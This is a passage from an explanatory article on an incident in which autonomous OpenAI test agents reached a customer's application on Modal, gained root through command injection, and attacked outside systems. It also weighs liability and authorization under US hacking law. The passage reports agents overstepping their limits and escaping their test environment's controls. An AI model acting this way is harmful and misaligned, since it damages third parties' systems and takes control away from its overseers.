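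After the attack, OpenAI blocked all outgoing network access from the environment that ran these tests and later removed Artifactory from it. The block is a stricter form of the outbound limits Modal recommends to its customers. Either OpenAI or the customer could have greatly reduced the damage with a network block that worked, but OpenAI had far more reason to expect an attack.

The customer and Modal made the agents' work easier, and the customer should have known that someone might misuse the application. But OpenAI remains responsible despite the open endpoint, because it put the agents in a position to misuse it.

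### Whether the agents had authorization

No criminal charge or civil claim about the Modal step appears to have become public by early December 2026, and the law firms that have written about the incident concentrate on Hugging Face. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated this as a yes-or-no question of whether a person was entitled to enter that part of the computer. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that collecting data from web pages open to everyone was probably not access without authorization. By that reasoning, the agents may have been free to send a program to a service that ran programs for anyone. Gaining root access could be different, especially through the command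 injection, which got around the way the application was supposed to work. But if ordinary submissions already ran as root, as Hatagale's account suggests, there may have been no restriction to bypass. Intent would also be hard to show, because no person is known to have chosen to enter the application. Alston & Bird (2026) considers it a crime for a human to knowingly break into another organisation's systems through an unknown flaw, but finds the question more complex for an autonomous agent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) also treats a company's liability for such an agent as an open question. Schneier asked why OpenAI did not face charges and compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that also got out of control. The worm's creator was convicted under the same law, but he had released the program himself.
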